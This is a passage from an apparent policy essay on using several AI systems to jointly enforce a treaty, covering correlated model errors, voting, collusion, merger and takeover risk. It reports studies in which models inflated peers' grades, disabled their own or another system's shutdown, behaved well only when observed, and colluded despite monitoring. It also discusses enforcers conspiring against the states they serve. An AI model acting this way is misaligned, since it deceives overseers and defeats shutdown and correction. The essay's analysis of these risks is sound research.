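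Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Much of this improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times and accounts for 218 of the 387 average failures. The worst groups of three failed 419 times, because voting can't remove a mistake that most of the voters share.

Results were similar on other programming tasks. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models solve 224 problems. A vote among five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of that possible improvement.

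Some engineers use disagreement between versions of a program as a signal to stop. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway system that ran two separately written programs and turned the signals red whenever their results differed. Enforcers have no comparable safe default, because if they do nothing whenever they disagree, an aggressor may win before they settle the question.

### Language models make the same mistakes

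The evidence so far gives the parties little reason to expect that models from rival companies or rival countries will differ more than programs do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. On another set, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

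Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even if they came from different companies and had different architectures. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models. They compared each model with similarly capable ones from other developers and adjusted for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Question difficulty did not seem to explain much of the trend.

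This matters for a joint enforcer because only very capable systems could do the job. If the trend continues, the candidates will be the models with the most similar mistakes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out what such similarity does to a vote. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. If k voters have errors with an average correlation of φ, they carry as much information as

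k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent voters. With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, this comes to about 2.2. Adding more models of the same kind could never raise it above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, when independence would have implied fewer than one. The panel got 72.0% right and its best member got 71.8%.

People disagreed about many of these questions, and Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people, so the panel's accuracy is weak evidence of how well it would judge clear breaches of a treaty. The correlation is still worrying because the panel included models from American, Chinese and French companies. This suggests that the enforcers' errors would not be independent even if the United States built some of them and China built the others.

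A vote can even be less accurate than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that 15 models voting together answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best of them answered 90.5% alone. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority often chose an attractive wrong answer. In *Hidden Clones* (2026), a study of 17 models that answer questions about images, models from one family sometimes outvoted the best model because they shared an error. If one country supplied several closely related enforcers, they could form a similar voting bloc without anyone intending it.

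Choosing more varied models helps a little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a simple formula for the chance that two models both accept the same false claim. If p₁ and p₂ are their error rates on false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors, it is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. If two enforcers each accept 5% of false claims, this would reduce the share of false claims that both accept from 2.0% to 1.5%, compared with 0.25% if their errors were independent. If the enforcer from the different family accepted 8% instead of 5%, both would accept 1.9%, and nearly all the benefit would be gone. In the experiments of Gorbett and colleagues, mixing families reduced shared errors from 9.8% to 8.9% with one way of reading the models' judgements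 and slightly increased them with another.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, argue that variety protects a group only if it is relevant to the failure in question. They estimated how differently 38 models produce text by measuring how well their responses compress together. Groups of five chosen for this kind of variety gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than groups of similar ability, though their failures were still far from independent.

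All these studies measure wrong answers, but an enforcer could also have the wrong goals. There is less evidence about whether bad goals are correlated across models, though there is some reason to fear that they are, because developers train their models in similar ways. Järviniemi and colleagues saw behaviour like that of Mythos 5 in models from other companies. Tieman and Markou also mention the 2026 Hugging Face hack, in which hundreds of AI agents took part in harmful activity that no operator had approved, and few agents refused.

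### Measuring the shared part

The parties could try to measure the shared risk before relying on a vote, but comparing the enforcers two at a time isn't enough. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proved that groups with the same error rates and the same correlations between every pair can still differ in how often all their members fail together.

For example, suppose two groups of three enforcers take 100 very hard tests. In the first group, all three enforcers fail the same 25 tests, and each also fails another 25 that the other two pass. In the second group, each pair fails a different set of 25 tests together, and nobody fails the remaining 25. In both groups, every enforcer fails 50 tests and every pair shares 25 failures. Yet a majority vote fails 25 tests in the first group and 75 in the second.

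Chen also tested 67 models from 21 providers on competition mathematics. On 5.2% of the questions, every model was wrong, more than twice the share predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. This rests on only 17 questions, so the true rate could be from about 3% to 8%. No vote among these models could have answered those 17 questions correctly.

Rare failures are hard to measure. If two enforcers independently fail in one case in 10,000, they fail together in one case in 100 million, and the parties would need hundreds of millions of realistic tests to confirm that rate. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments therefore can't justify the assumption of independence for software that must almost never fail.

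Testers also need to know the right answers, which they often won't in a real dispute. Gorbett and colleagues partly get around this by asking two models about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is larger than 72 and whether it is smaller. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, even if the tester can't do the arithmetic. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in ten pairs out of 100, and in six of those they also both accept the true one. The check reveals those six but misses the other four, where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because a tester who doesn't know the answers can't tell these pairs from ones the models got right.

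Parties that can't measure the shared part can still try to reduce it. Knight and Leveson note that hardware designers don't rely on chance to make their backups different. For instance, after an aircraft crashed because one vibration disabled all three parts of a triply redundant system, the lesson was to look for shared weaknesses in advance. The parties could require each enforcer to have separate training data, chips and satellites, and check that no single fault could affect every enforcer. They couldn't do this for the treaty, because all the enforcers have to follow the same one.

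### When one failure is enough

Variety among enforcers is hard to achieve but helps when they vote. It becomes a danger if they guard separate territories instead. In Forethought's proposal, each nightwatchman guards its own star system, where no other can outvote it. If they all share one design, a single bug could affect every settled system. Varied designs avoid this, but the more designs there are, the more likely one of them is flawed. A single flawed nightwatchman might let its colonists do something that destroys everyone else.

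Suppose seven enforcers each guard one territory, and each design has a 5% chance of being flawed. If the flaws are independent, the chance that at least one territory fails is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. If all seven use the same design, that chance is 5%, but a flaw would make all seven territories fail together.

| What counts as disaster | One design used seven times | Seven independent designs |
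|---|---|---|
| Three or more faults in a group that votes | 5% | 0.4% |
| A fault in any territory | 5% | 30% |
| Faults in every territory | 5% | Less than one in a billion |

On average, 0.35 territories fail with or without variety, so variety only changes how the failures are spread. Spreading them out is better if the damage stays local, as when an enforcer fails to stop a border skirmish. But if any failure would harm everyone, as when an enforcer misses a laboratory making a deadly virus, it is better to concentrate them. A joint enforcer on Earth would probably have to handle both kinds of threat.

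The builders could combine the two arrangements by designing seven different enforcers that vote, then putting a copy of this voting group in every territory. If the designs' flaws are independent, the chance that any territory fails falls from 30% to 0.4%. Because the copies work or fail together, this is lower than the chance of at least one failure among seven separately designed groups, which is about 2.6%. But each territory would need seven enforcers instead of one, and if half of the risk is shared, the copied groups would still fail 2.5% of the time, everywhere at once.

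## Several enforcers: collusion, merger and conflict

Voting protects the parties when one enforcer makes a mistake, but not when the enforcers have agreed in advance how to vote. Enforcers with their own aims might conspire against the parties, cover for each other or go to war. Whether they keep each other honest depends on what each gains by it.

### What Madison's checks need

The best-known argument for guardians who check each other comes from the debate over the US Constitution. In *Federalist No. 51* (1788), James Madison considered how to stop the legislature, the executive and the courts from taking over each other's powers. He thought written limits were inadequate and wanted a structure in which the branches would keep each other "in their proper places". Officials in each branch would have the legal means and personal motives to resist the others. "Ambition must be made to counteract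 ambition," he wrote. A president who wants to keep his power will defend the presidency against Congress, and this helps citizens whether or not he cares about them.

Madison added that a government of angels would need no controls, and the same would be true of a single enforcer with perfect goals. Having several enforcers is meant for parties that doubt they can build such an enforcer.

Dividing power among several offices limits it only if their holders have rival interests. This is why *Federalist 51* insists on independent pay. Judges whose salaries depended on the legislature would be independent only in name. The officeholders also need comparable strength. Madison expected the legislature to dominate any republic, so he proposed splitting it into two chambers. Someone outside must also be able to reward whoever does the checking. Voters, for example, may reelect a senator for exposing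 a corrupt president. Madison regarded the people as the primary control on government and the checks between branches as an extra precaution.

The parties would have to play the part of the voters for joint enforcers. Suppose again that party A has a strength of 50 and party B has 40, and that they build three enforcers with a strength of 60 each. One enforcer of 180 could easily defeat both parties, but three of 60 are much easier to control as long as some stay loyal.

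| Enforcers that turn on the parties | Their strength | Strength of the parties and the loyal enforcers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 210 |
| 2 | 120 | 150 |
| 3 | 180 | 90 |

The parties could therefore have much more enforcement in total than they could safely give to a single system. But they would lose if all three enforcers conspired, or if A joined two of them, since that coalition would have 170 against the combined 100 of B and the remaining enforcer.

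Rival interests are harder to arrange, because Madison's method relies on the self-interest that people who align AI systems try to remove. An enforcer that wants only to uphold the treaty will expose a corrupt colleague without a reward, because the corruption threatens the treaty. One that wants power needs a reward, and the most tempting one is the other enforcer's machines. If the first enforcer exposes the second and receives its 60, it has 120. If it then exposes the third, it has 180 and nobody can control it. The parties would do better to dismantle the guilty enforcer and build a replacement, but they would have to be able to build it without the existing enforcers' help.

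### An argument about private police

Economists arguing about anarchy have produced the closest theory of enforcers with nobody above them. Some libertarians propose a society without a state, where people buy protection from competing private agencies. If one agency's client accuses another agency's client of burglary, the agencies could fight over it. Because fighting is expensive, the economist David Friedman and others expect them to agree on an arbitrator instead.

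Tyler Cowen objected in 1992 that protection agencies, unlike supermarkets, need their competitors' cooperation, because nobody wants to hire an agency whose decisions the other agencies ignore. Banks similarly need other banks to honour their cheques.

*Outline of a Critique of Tyler Cowen's "Law as a Public Good"* (Caplan, 1993) summarises Cowen's argument that a network of enforcement agencies can hold a cartel together more easily than ordinary firms can. Cartels usually fail because members secretly undercut the agreed price or newcomers openly do. A network of agencies can expel the cheats and refuse to admit the newcomers, who then go out of business. The agencies could then divide up the territory and collect taxes, which would make them a state.

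Friedman replied that nobody would have to punish an outlaw agency, because it would lose its customers anyway. Cowen, in *Rejoinder to David Friedman on the Economics of Anarchy*, pointed out that an outlaw might attract people by promising never to hand over guilty customers. The other agencies would have to attack it or cut off all relations with it, and they could do the same to an agency that refused to join a cartel. Cowen didn't think having many agencies would help, because if there are too many to organise a cartel, there are also too many to organise the punishment of outlaws.

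Cowen and Sutter (1999) generalised the argument in *The Costs of Cooperation*. People who can organise to provide something that benefits everyone can also organise against outsiders, so the same conditions support public goods, business cartels and racial discrimination. Benson (1999) similarly argued in *An Economic Theory of the Evolution of Governance* that the institutions that let people govern themselves can also help those who are good at violence to organise extortion.

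Caplan answered by distinguishing two kinds of boycott. An agency will refuse to deal with a violent outlaw out of self-interest, because the outlaw might kill its employees. But refusing to deal with an agency that merely charges less means giving up a profitable trade for the benefit of the whole industry. The agencies might therefore be able to keep up the first boycott but not the second. Ten years later, Caplan and Stringham (2003) made this their main reply in *Networks, Law, and the Paradox of Cooperation*, saying that Cowen had failed to separate self-enforcing cooperation from other kinds.

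Cowen and Sutter (2005), in *Conflict, Cooperation and Competition in Anarchy*, conceded that a cartel takes more organisation than arbitration does, but denied that arbitration is as simple as agreeing which side of the road to drive on. Two agencies, Able and Baker, each most want to press their client's case and see the other back down, but would rather back down than fight. The dispute can end peacefully with either agency backing down, but only one of those two outcomes respects the victim's rights. If the agencies expect many more disputes, each has a reason to fight early to establish that the other will back down.

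An arbitrator can settle who should back down, but the agencies must still decide who may arbitrate, which rules apply, who belongs to the network and what happens to members who ignore a ruling. A group that can decide all this can also vote not to arbitrate with a new agency, which Cowen and Sutter call Young Guns. A member such as Able might want to make its own deal with Young Guns to avoid a fight. But it would risk expulsion, and customers might leave it for an agency that refused to deal. Unlike a shop in a price cartel, Able may gain nothing by breaking the group's agreement.

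Cowen and Sutter also give historical examples. Medieval merchants boycotted cities whose princes had seized a merchant's property. A prince short of trade had good reason to treat the few remaining merchants well, which tempted others to return, so merchants needed guilds that could expel anyone who broke a boycott. The guilds often went on to keep out competitors. In the early 1900s, American colleges set up what became the National Collegiate Athletic Association to limit violence in football. In 1952 it approved measures to punish members that paid their players.

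### How the argument changes for AI enforcers

Suppose one of three joint enforcers starts taking orders from A. The other two have to notice, agree that it is guilty, and combine their forces before the rogue enforcer can stop them. Cowen's argument applies directly here, because enforcers able to do that could also combine their forces against the parties.

Caplan's distinction is less reassuring here than it was for private police. If the third enforcer attacks the first, the first will defend itself for its own sake. But if the third merely overlooks A's breaches, the first is unharmed, and confronting the third could leave it worse off. Selfish enforcers would then have good reason to live in peace with each other and little reason to stop each other from abusing the parties.

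Human customers can punish a cartel by hiring an agency that refuses to join it. To give enforcers a similar reason to inform on a planned takeover, the parties would have to offer an informer more than it could expect to gain by taking part. If three enforcers would each get 100 from a takeover and think it has an 80% chance of success, the reward must be worth more than 80. If ten enforcers shared the same 300 with the same chance of success, any reward above 24 would be enough. The informer must also believe that the parties will survive long enough to pay it, and that they will still do so once they are safe.

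Caplan thought protection agencies would form only a weak network. Most crime is local, so agencies in distant cities would rarely deal with each other. They could follow established customs instead of negotiating every rule, and an agency that had quarrelled with the others could still guard buildings. Joint enforcers, by contrast, would deal with each other constantly, follow a recently designed treaty, and have no other work to fall back on. They might also share satellites and launch controls. By Caplan's criteria, they would form a strong network, the kind that can punish members for refusing to collude.

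A power to expel bad enforcers could make this worse. In another of Cowen and Sutter's examples, one agency lets its customers use drugs while all the others enforce prohibition. If a two-thirds vote is enough to expel a member, the majority can force the tolerant agency to change its rules. Similarly, two corrupt enforcers out of three could threaten to expel an honest one unless it accepted their reading of the treaty. The parties can avoid this by keeping the power of expulsion for themselves.

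Some of Cowen's critics put more weight on belief. Friedman thought that restraint inside "the men with guns" is the main thing that prevents a military coup. A later reply to Cowen and Sutter, published by Mises Daily, also gives ideology the crucial role. These critics may well be right about people, but their argument supports having several AI enforcers only if at least some of the enforcers want the treaty kept. The parties would still need Hurwicz's intervenors, but they could tolerate a few of them failing.

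### Different goals and a shared successor

Giving enforcers different goals would not necessarily stop them from colluding, because enforcers with incompatible goals can still both gain by working together. Suppose two enforcers want to use the world's resources for different things. Under the treaty, the parties control 98% of the resources and each enforcer controls 1%. If the enforcers seized everything and tossed a coin for it, each would get 50% on average, fifty times what it has now. They could not both gain if their goals were exact opposites, so that whatever one gained the other lost, but nobody can specify the goals of a trained AI model that precisely.

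The enforcers' distrust of each other may protect the parties better than their differences do. The weaker enforcer may refuse to join a takeover because it expects the stronger one to turn on it next, as in the model of the three-person junta.

AI systems might be better than states at solving this commitment problem. If two AIs can easily build and verify a shared successor, as Dai suggested, neither has to trust the other after the merger. Dai thought this might lead any society of AIs to merge into one, and the AIs in the Consensus-1 scenarios merge when forces are already on the brink of war. The parties would then have a single enforcer that they had neither designed nor inspected.

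Three enforcers might merge even if they all wanted to uphold the treaty, because they might decide that one combined system would do it better, without disputes or duplicated work. They might be right, but the parties would lose the protection they had built three systems to get. The parties could forbid mergers in the treaty, but an enforcer would then have to obey a rule that seemed to make its job harder. Keeping the enforcers on separate hardware under different parties' physical control would help, as long as the enforcers were too weak to seize the hardware.

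### Drexler's case for many systems

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, argues that researchers give up too easily on checks between AI systems, often because they assume that superintelligent systems will inevitably collude. He says designers only have to prevent collusion in the group of systems they build, not in every possible group.

Drexler is describing systems that answer difficult questions. Some propose answers, and others check those answers for errors or deception. The table compares the conditions that Drexler expects to disrupt collusion with those that joint enforcers would face.

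| Condition | Systems that answer questions | Joint enforcers |
|---|---|---|
| There are many systems | Builders can add more cheaply | Each may need its own forces, so there are likely to be few |
| A plot fails unless all take part | One critic can expose a false answer | A warning helps only if someone can still act on it |
| The systems differ and have opposing tasks | Some propose answers while others attack them | Builders can vary them, but all serve the same treaty |
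| Communication is limited | Designers decide what passes between them | They have to coordinate operations |
| Decisions are separate and hard for other systems to observe | Each question can start afresh | They watch each other for decades |
| They share little knowledge of their situation | Training can leave it out | They must know the treaty and the forces involved |

The first two conditions help most when they hold together. Suppose each enforcer has a 10% chance of exposing any plot, independently of the others, and one informer is enough to stop it. A plot then stays secret 73% of the time among three enforcers, 48% among seven, and 12% among 20. But if all the enforcers have the same disposition, so that either all would inform or none would, the plot stays secret 90% of the time however many there are. Shared training could therefore undermine protection against conspiracy in the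 same way it undermines protection against faults.

Barry, Hatfield and colleagues argue in *Not from Concentrate* that having more and smaller firms doesn't necessarily reduce the risk of collusion in industries where competitors also have to work together. Firms that take part in each other's projects have strong ways to reward cooperation and punish defection. Enforcers that depend on each other's sensors and votes would be in a similar position, so having more of them may do less to prevent collusion.

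Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, objected that people shouldn't expect to outwit 20 entities much smarter than themselves that could all gain by cooperating. He argued that the entities might find a way to cooperate that nobody had thought of. Drexler answered that dismissing such a promising approach requires something closer to a theorem than a general appeal to the systems' intelligence.

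Drexler's standard, that a group that won't collude is possible, seems right for deciding what to research. People can often notice and ignore bad advice from a panel of question-answering systems. But if nobody can switch the enforcers off, the parties need good reason to think that the group they have built won't collude and will stay that way.

They could still apply Drexler's conditions where those conditions fit best, in the review of proposed strikes. A large panel of isolated, differently trained systems, with no weapons and no lasting memory, could examine the evidence behind each strike, and the weapons would accept only orders the panel had approved. The enforcers would then have to deceive many of these systems before using force. But this works only if someone keeps the panel's systems isolated and stops the enforcers from taking over the weapons' controls.

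### How AI models treat other models

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) tested how eight leading models behave when doing a task properly would lead to another AI system's shutdown. The tasks were ordinary, such as grading the other system's work or managing the files it was stored in. The models learned about their past dealings with that system, but nobody told them to protect it.

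All eight models protected another AI system in at least some cases, for instance by giving it higher marks than it deserved or disabling the shutdown process. The rates varied widely, reaching 99% for some combinations of model and task. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a system it had worked well with in 99.7% of trials. Models protected cooperative systems more often, but also protected some uncooperative ones. They also protected themselves more when they had information about another system. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31% of trials when it had this information, compared with 1% when it did not.

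Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, often refuses such tasks openly, calling the shutdown unethical and asking for an appeals process. An open refusal would be much better for the parties than a false report, since they would at least know they needed another inspector. But the bad enforcer would still be running until they found one.

*Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the models, confirmed the effect and its direction but not its exact size. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within ten percentage points of the originals, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter and colleagues also got different results when they retested Gemini 3 Flash, perhaps because the model behind the service had changed.

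The replication also replaced the other AI with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad review. The models protected the human about as often as the AI, which counts against the idea that they are loyal to AI systems in particular. Potter and colleagues don't know the cause, but suggest that the models may be playing a role or overapplying their training to avoid harm. Whatever the cause, an enforcer that is reluctant to condemn anyone would be a poor judge of other enforcers, and perhaps of the parties.

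Training may change how this tendency appears without reducing it. The replication followed one small model, OLMo-3-7B, through three stages of training, and the combined rate of the four behaviours stayed roughly level at 16.3, 17.5 and 15.1. Moving the other system's files to safety fell from 9.1 to 2.8, but behaving well only under observation rose from 0.7 to 5.0. Parties that tested only for moving files would see a large improvement. These results may not hold for larger models, since the larger Qwen3.5 models generally protected other systems less than the smaller ones did.

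Telling AI enforcers that they are being monitored may not reduce collusion much. *Position* (2026), a paper on collusion among AI agents that make market decisions, describes experiments in which researchers told the agents that their behaviour, reasoning or both would be monitored. This generally made collusion only marginally less severe. In one set-up, the agents colluded significantly more after learning that their reasoning would be monitored, but their reasoning did not look noticeably more or less suspicious. The models that rated the reasoning were small, so stronger monitors might have detected more.

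In a real case, the 2026 Hugging Face hack, OpenAI's internal agents had set up their own message board and took unauthorised actions to help each other, according to the replication. None of this shows that future enforcers would plot to take power. In these experiments the models mostly did a favour for one other system, and they had much less to gain than an enforcer would. But the parties would be relying on each enforcer to report another even when the report would get the other shut down, and the tested models were often unreliable in that situation.

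### Armies that watch armies

Governments have long used some armed forces to guard against others. A ruler who fears a coup may create a presidential guard or a militarised police force outside the army's chain of command, a practice political scientists call counterbalancing. Erica De Bruin studied security forces in 110 countries over 50 years. She found that coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who used counterbalancing, because the plotters had to win over or defeat a second force.

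De Bruin also found serious drawbacks to counterbalancing. It can anger the regular army enough to provoke new coup attempts, and the risk is higher in the year after a ruler creates a new force. When a second force resists a coup that might have ended in a day, the fighting can turn into a civil war.

An existing enforcer might react in the same way if the parties started to build another. It would soon lose some of its power, and its best chance to prevent this would come before the new one was ready. The parties should therefore build all their enforcers together and arm them at the same rate. This doesn't remove the danger, because they will eventually have to replace an enforcer.

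An army strong enough to protect a state can also overthrow its government, a problem R. Blake McMahon and Branislav Slantchev called the guardianship dilemma. Their 2015 account of it is more hopeful. In their model, disloyal generals have to defeat the ruler and then face the state's enemies, so a strong foreign enemy can make an army more loyal. The danger comes when the ruler and the army disagree about how serious the threat is, because the army may have less reason to stay loyal than the ruler thinks.

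A joint enforcer that overthrew the parties would still have to face the other enforcers. Suppose loyalty is worth 40 to it, ruling alone is worth 100, and it has a 60% chance of defeating the parties. If it then has a 50% chance of surviving the other enforcers, a takeover is worth only 30, so it stays loyal. But if it has secretly found a weakness in the others and puts that chance at 90%, a takeover is worth 54. The parties might still be relying on the 50% estimate.

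The comparison with armies has limits. Soldiers can desert or refuse to fire on fellow citizens, and rulers can promote officers they trust. AI enforcers may offer fewer of these safeguards, but the parties could inspect the enforcers' designs, which a ruler cannot do with a general.

### Deadlock and war

Even enforcers that never collude can deadlock and fail to act. In Fearon's model, an even split is worth 5 to A and taking everything is worth 10. If the enforcers would respond to a breach by taking everything from A, A gains by cheating only if it thinks the chance of deadlock is above one half. If they would only restore the even split, A loses only the resources it spent on a failed attempt, so even a small chance of deadlock makes cheating attractive. Enforcers that sometimes fail to act therefore have to punish breaches as well as undo them.

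Deadlock may come from disagreement or from an enforcer that A has captured, but it can also happen when every enforcer wants the breach stopped. Suppose each enforcer gains 100 if the breach is stopped, any enforcer that acts loses 20, and they can't communicate. A single enforcer would always act, but each of several may wait for another to do it. If they all follow the same strategy and none could do better by switching alone, the chance that nobody acts is 4% with two enforcers, 9% with three and 15% with seven.

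The treaty could solve this by naming the enforcer that must act first, but A would then know which one to bribe or attack. Letting the enforcers talk to each other would also solve it, but Drexler's case against collusion depends partly on limiting what they can say.

Too little agreement between enforcers can also lead to war, even if both are faithful to the treaty. Suppose China builds the weather-forecasting centre that could also plan missile strikes. One enforcer considers it a breach and sends drones to close it, while another considers it legal and sends drones to defend it. They are now in the same position as Able and Baker. Either could back down, but each may think that doing so would betray the treaty and encourage the other to overrule it again.

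A court could decide which enforcer backs down, as long as both enforcers had agreed to obey it even when they were sure it was wrong. The parties could act as that court in some disputes, but not in disputes between themselves.

Even without any dispute about the treaty, an enforcer falling behind another would have the same reason to attack early that a declining state has. A and B would have replaced a possible war between themselves with a possible war on their territory between machines stronger than they were.

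The parties could lower this risk by limiting each enforcer's growth and stationing its forces where they could not destroy the other enforcers in a surprise attack. The parties would also want each enforcer to share enough information to show that it was keeping to its limits. These measures amount to an arms control treaty between the enforcers, which someone would have to enforce.

### Who keeps the conditions in place

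Hanson's *Law as a Regulated Private Good* (2000) proposed a compromise in the debate about private police. Hanson agreed with Friedman that outlaw agencies would probably lose customers even without much coordination, and with Caplan that agencies might not need a strong network. But the danger of collusion still seemed serious enough that Hanson suggested antitrust regulation of private law.

Joint enforcers would need a regulator too. It would have to keep them similar in strength, block mergers, replace enforcers that failed, reward those that exposed a plot, and settle disputes before they turned into war. The enforcers could do some of this work themselves, but if they did all of it, a majority of them could rewrite the conditions meant to restrain that majority.

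The parties are the natural choice. They could do this as long as they and any loyal enforcers were together strong enough to defeat the rest. For example, two parties might have 50 and 40 units of power and build three equally powerful enforcers. Each enforcer would have to stay below 90 units if the parties could count on one staying loyal, but below 30 if all three might conspire. The higher limit would allow the enforcers up to three times as much power in total, but the parties would be trusting that one enforcer would refuse to join a plot.

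If the parties can keep rewarding, replacing and separating the enforcers, mutual checking ends the regress as Hurwicz's elected supervisors do, with people whom the guardians protect and who can dismiss them. The parties would have to do this for as long as the enforcers existed, and A would have to help even when a merger or a biased enforcer would benefit A at B's expense. If the enforcers grow too strong for this, the parties' safety depends on at least one powerful enforcer choosing to resist the others, and on its winning if they fight.

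## Whether moving the problem makes it smaller

A joint enforcer might betray both states, but without one, either state may still gain a decisive strategic advantage and do what it likes with the other. Moving that power to an enforcer looks like an improvement if the enforcer is more likely to keep the agreement than the winning state would have been.

This rule needs a correction because an enforcer that goes wrong may ruin both states, whereas a state that breaks the deal ruins only its rival and does very well itself. The enforcer therefore has to be more trustworthy than the state by some margin, which a simple calculation can roughly estimate.

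### What the gamble is worth

Forethought's March 2026 essay proposing the impartial AI-run military gives an example in which the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser would fall to 1. They could instead agree to take 5,000 each.

Forethought assumes that both states value what they control on a logarithmic scale, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to them as going from 1,000 to 10,000. In base 10, 10,000 units are worth 4 and 1 unit is worth 0. The gamble gives each state an even chance of either, so it is worth 2 on average, the same as 100 units for certain. Each state would therefore prefer any guaranteed amount above 100 units to the gamble, and the even split gives it 5,000, worth about 3.7.

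The example assumes that the deal holds. The following extension to an enforcer that may fail is not Forethought's, and its probabilities are invented. Suppose the enforcer fails with probability f and leaves each side with 1 unit. The deal still beats the gamble as long as

(1 − f) × 3.7 > 2,

which allows a failure chance of up to 46%. The parties can tolerate so much risk because each already has a one-half chance of ending up with 1 unit if they race.

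An enforcer could do much worse than that. If its failure leaves each side with 0.001 units, the logarithm is −3, and the highest acceptable chance of failure drops to 25%. But racing might end in the same disaster, for instance if a hurried developer loses control of its AI. If the chance of such a disaster is 20%, racing is worth only 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1, and the parties should accept an enforcer with up to a 40% chance of failing.

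| What failure leaves each side | Chance that racing ends the same way | Highest acceptable chance that the enforcer fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 units | 0% | 25% |
| 0.001 units | 20% | 40% |
| 0.001 units | 50% | 63% |
| 0.000001 units | 0% | 18% |
| 0.000001 units | 20% | 34% |

The worse the disaster, the closer the acceptable risk from an enforcer comes to the risk from racing. If the disaster is human extinction, the parties would mainly compare how likely each course is to cause it. Someone who thinks racing is safe should therefore demand an almost perfect enforcer, while someone who thinks racing will probably kill everyone could reasonably accept a fairly unreliable one.

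The same numbers can be used to calculate how much more trustworthy the enforcer must be than the winning state. Suppose the winning state would honour an even split half the time without any enforcer. Its promise is worth 2.85, halfway between the gamble and the guaranteed split. To match this, an enforcer would have to keep the terms 77% of the time if its failure leaves each side with 1 unit, and 87% if it leaves them with 0.001.

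A state that is already ahead will be harder to persuade. If the United States has a 90% chance of winning, racing is worth 3.6 to it. A deal whose enforcer has a 10% chance of leaving everyone with 0.001 units would be worth only 3.3, even if it gave the United States all 10,000 units. But if racing has a 20% chance of the same disaster, it is worth only about 2.3 to the United States, which should then accept an even split under the enforcer, worth 3.0. The leader's decision may depend more on whether it thinks racing endangers itself than on how much it trusts the enforcer.

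### Who and what the sum omits

The calculation counts only the two parties. If those two divide all 10,000 units, India and Brazil may get nothing, though they would suffer as much as anyone if the enforcer failed. India and Brazil might still prefer the deal to a race. Forethought argues that two surviving powers would leave room for comparison and competition between systems, whereas a single autocrat could impose parochial values on everyone and leave them nowhere to go.

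The calculation also leaves out how long each outcome lasts. A bad government can fall, while an enforcer with stable goals might rule for as long as its machines run. But the state that wins the race might be just as hard to remove. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, warn that AI-driven surveillance could make a totalitarian regime unshakable. So an enforcer's permanence is a reason not to build it only if people would have a better chance of removing the winning state's government.

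The parties could also reduce what they have to enforce by promising the loser less, say 1,000 units instead of 5,000. The prospect of 9,000 or 1,000 units is still worth as much as 3,000 for certain, thirty times the value of the original gamble. To stop the winner from breaking an even split, someone must be able to destroy more than half of its 10,000 units, but just over a tenth is enough to enforce the smaller promise. A defeated rival with a few surviving missile submarines might be able to destroy that much without any enforcer.

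### Growing in step

The simplest arrangement is for both powers to grow at the same rate and watch each other. If one builds too fast or takes more than its share, the other retaliates in proportion. Forethought says this can work if each side can see what the other has, no single breach is decisive, and both are patient enough to care about future cooperation.

The Cold War SALT and START agreements limited nuclear arsenals and used satellites and inspections to verify compliance. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences as well, so that each side stayed vulnerable to the other and had less to gain by attacking. Two AI powers might likewise leave each side able to disable the other's systems.

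The weak point is the requirement that no breach be decisive. Suppose cooperation is worth 5 a year to A, and each year counts nine tenths as much as the one before. A would lose future cooperation worth 45 by cheating, which is enough to deter a breach worth 20 but not a decisive one worth 1,000. Forethought worries that a state could secretly amass the technology for a decisive breach.

The powers could also agree in stages, dividing only the resources they expect to use within 20 years and negotiating again later. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because nobody knew what Antarctica's resources would be worth. But a staged agreement, like an enforcer with an expiry date, would make both powers race to be ahead when the talks resume.

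### AI systems that bind their own state

Each state could instead use AI to commit itself in advance. Forethought compares one version to Dead Hand, a Soviet system meant to launch a nuclear counterattack even if the country's leaders were dead. An AI version could answer small breaches with small responses, and would retaliate even if its government had lost the nerve to. In another version, a state installs AI systems that would damage the state itself if it broke the deal. The rival would have to inspect these systems closely to be sure they would work that way.

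*Treaty-Following AI* proposes a less violent approach, in which an agent obeys its government except when an order would breach a particular treaty. Before acting, the agent could look for provisions that its plan might violate, weigh the plausible readings, consult the rulings of an agreed tribunal, and refuse if the risk of a breach was too high. For example, it would refuse its government's order to move chips to a secret laboratory.

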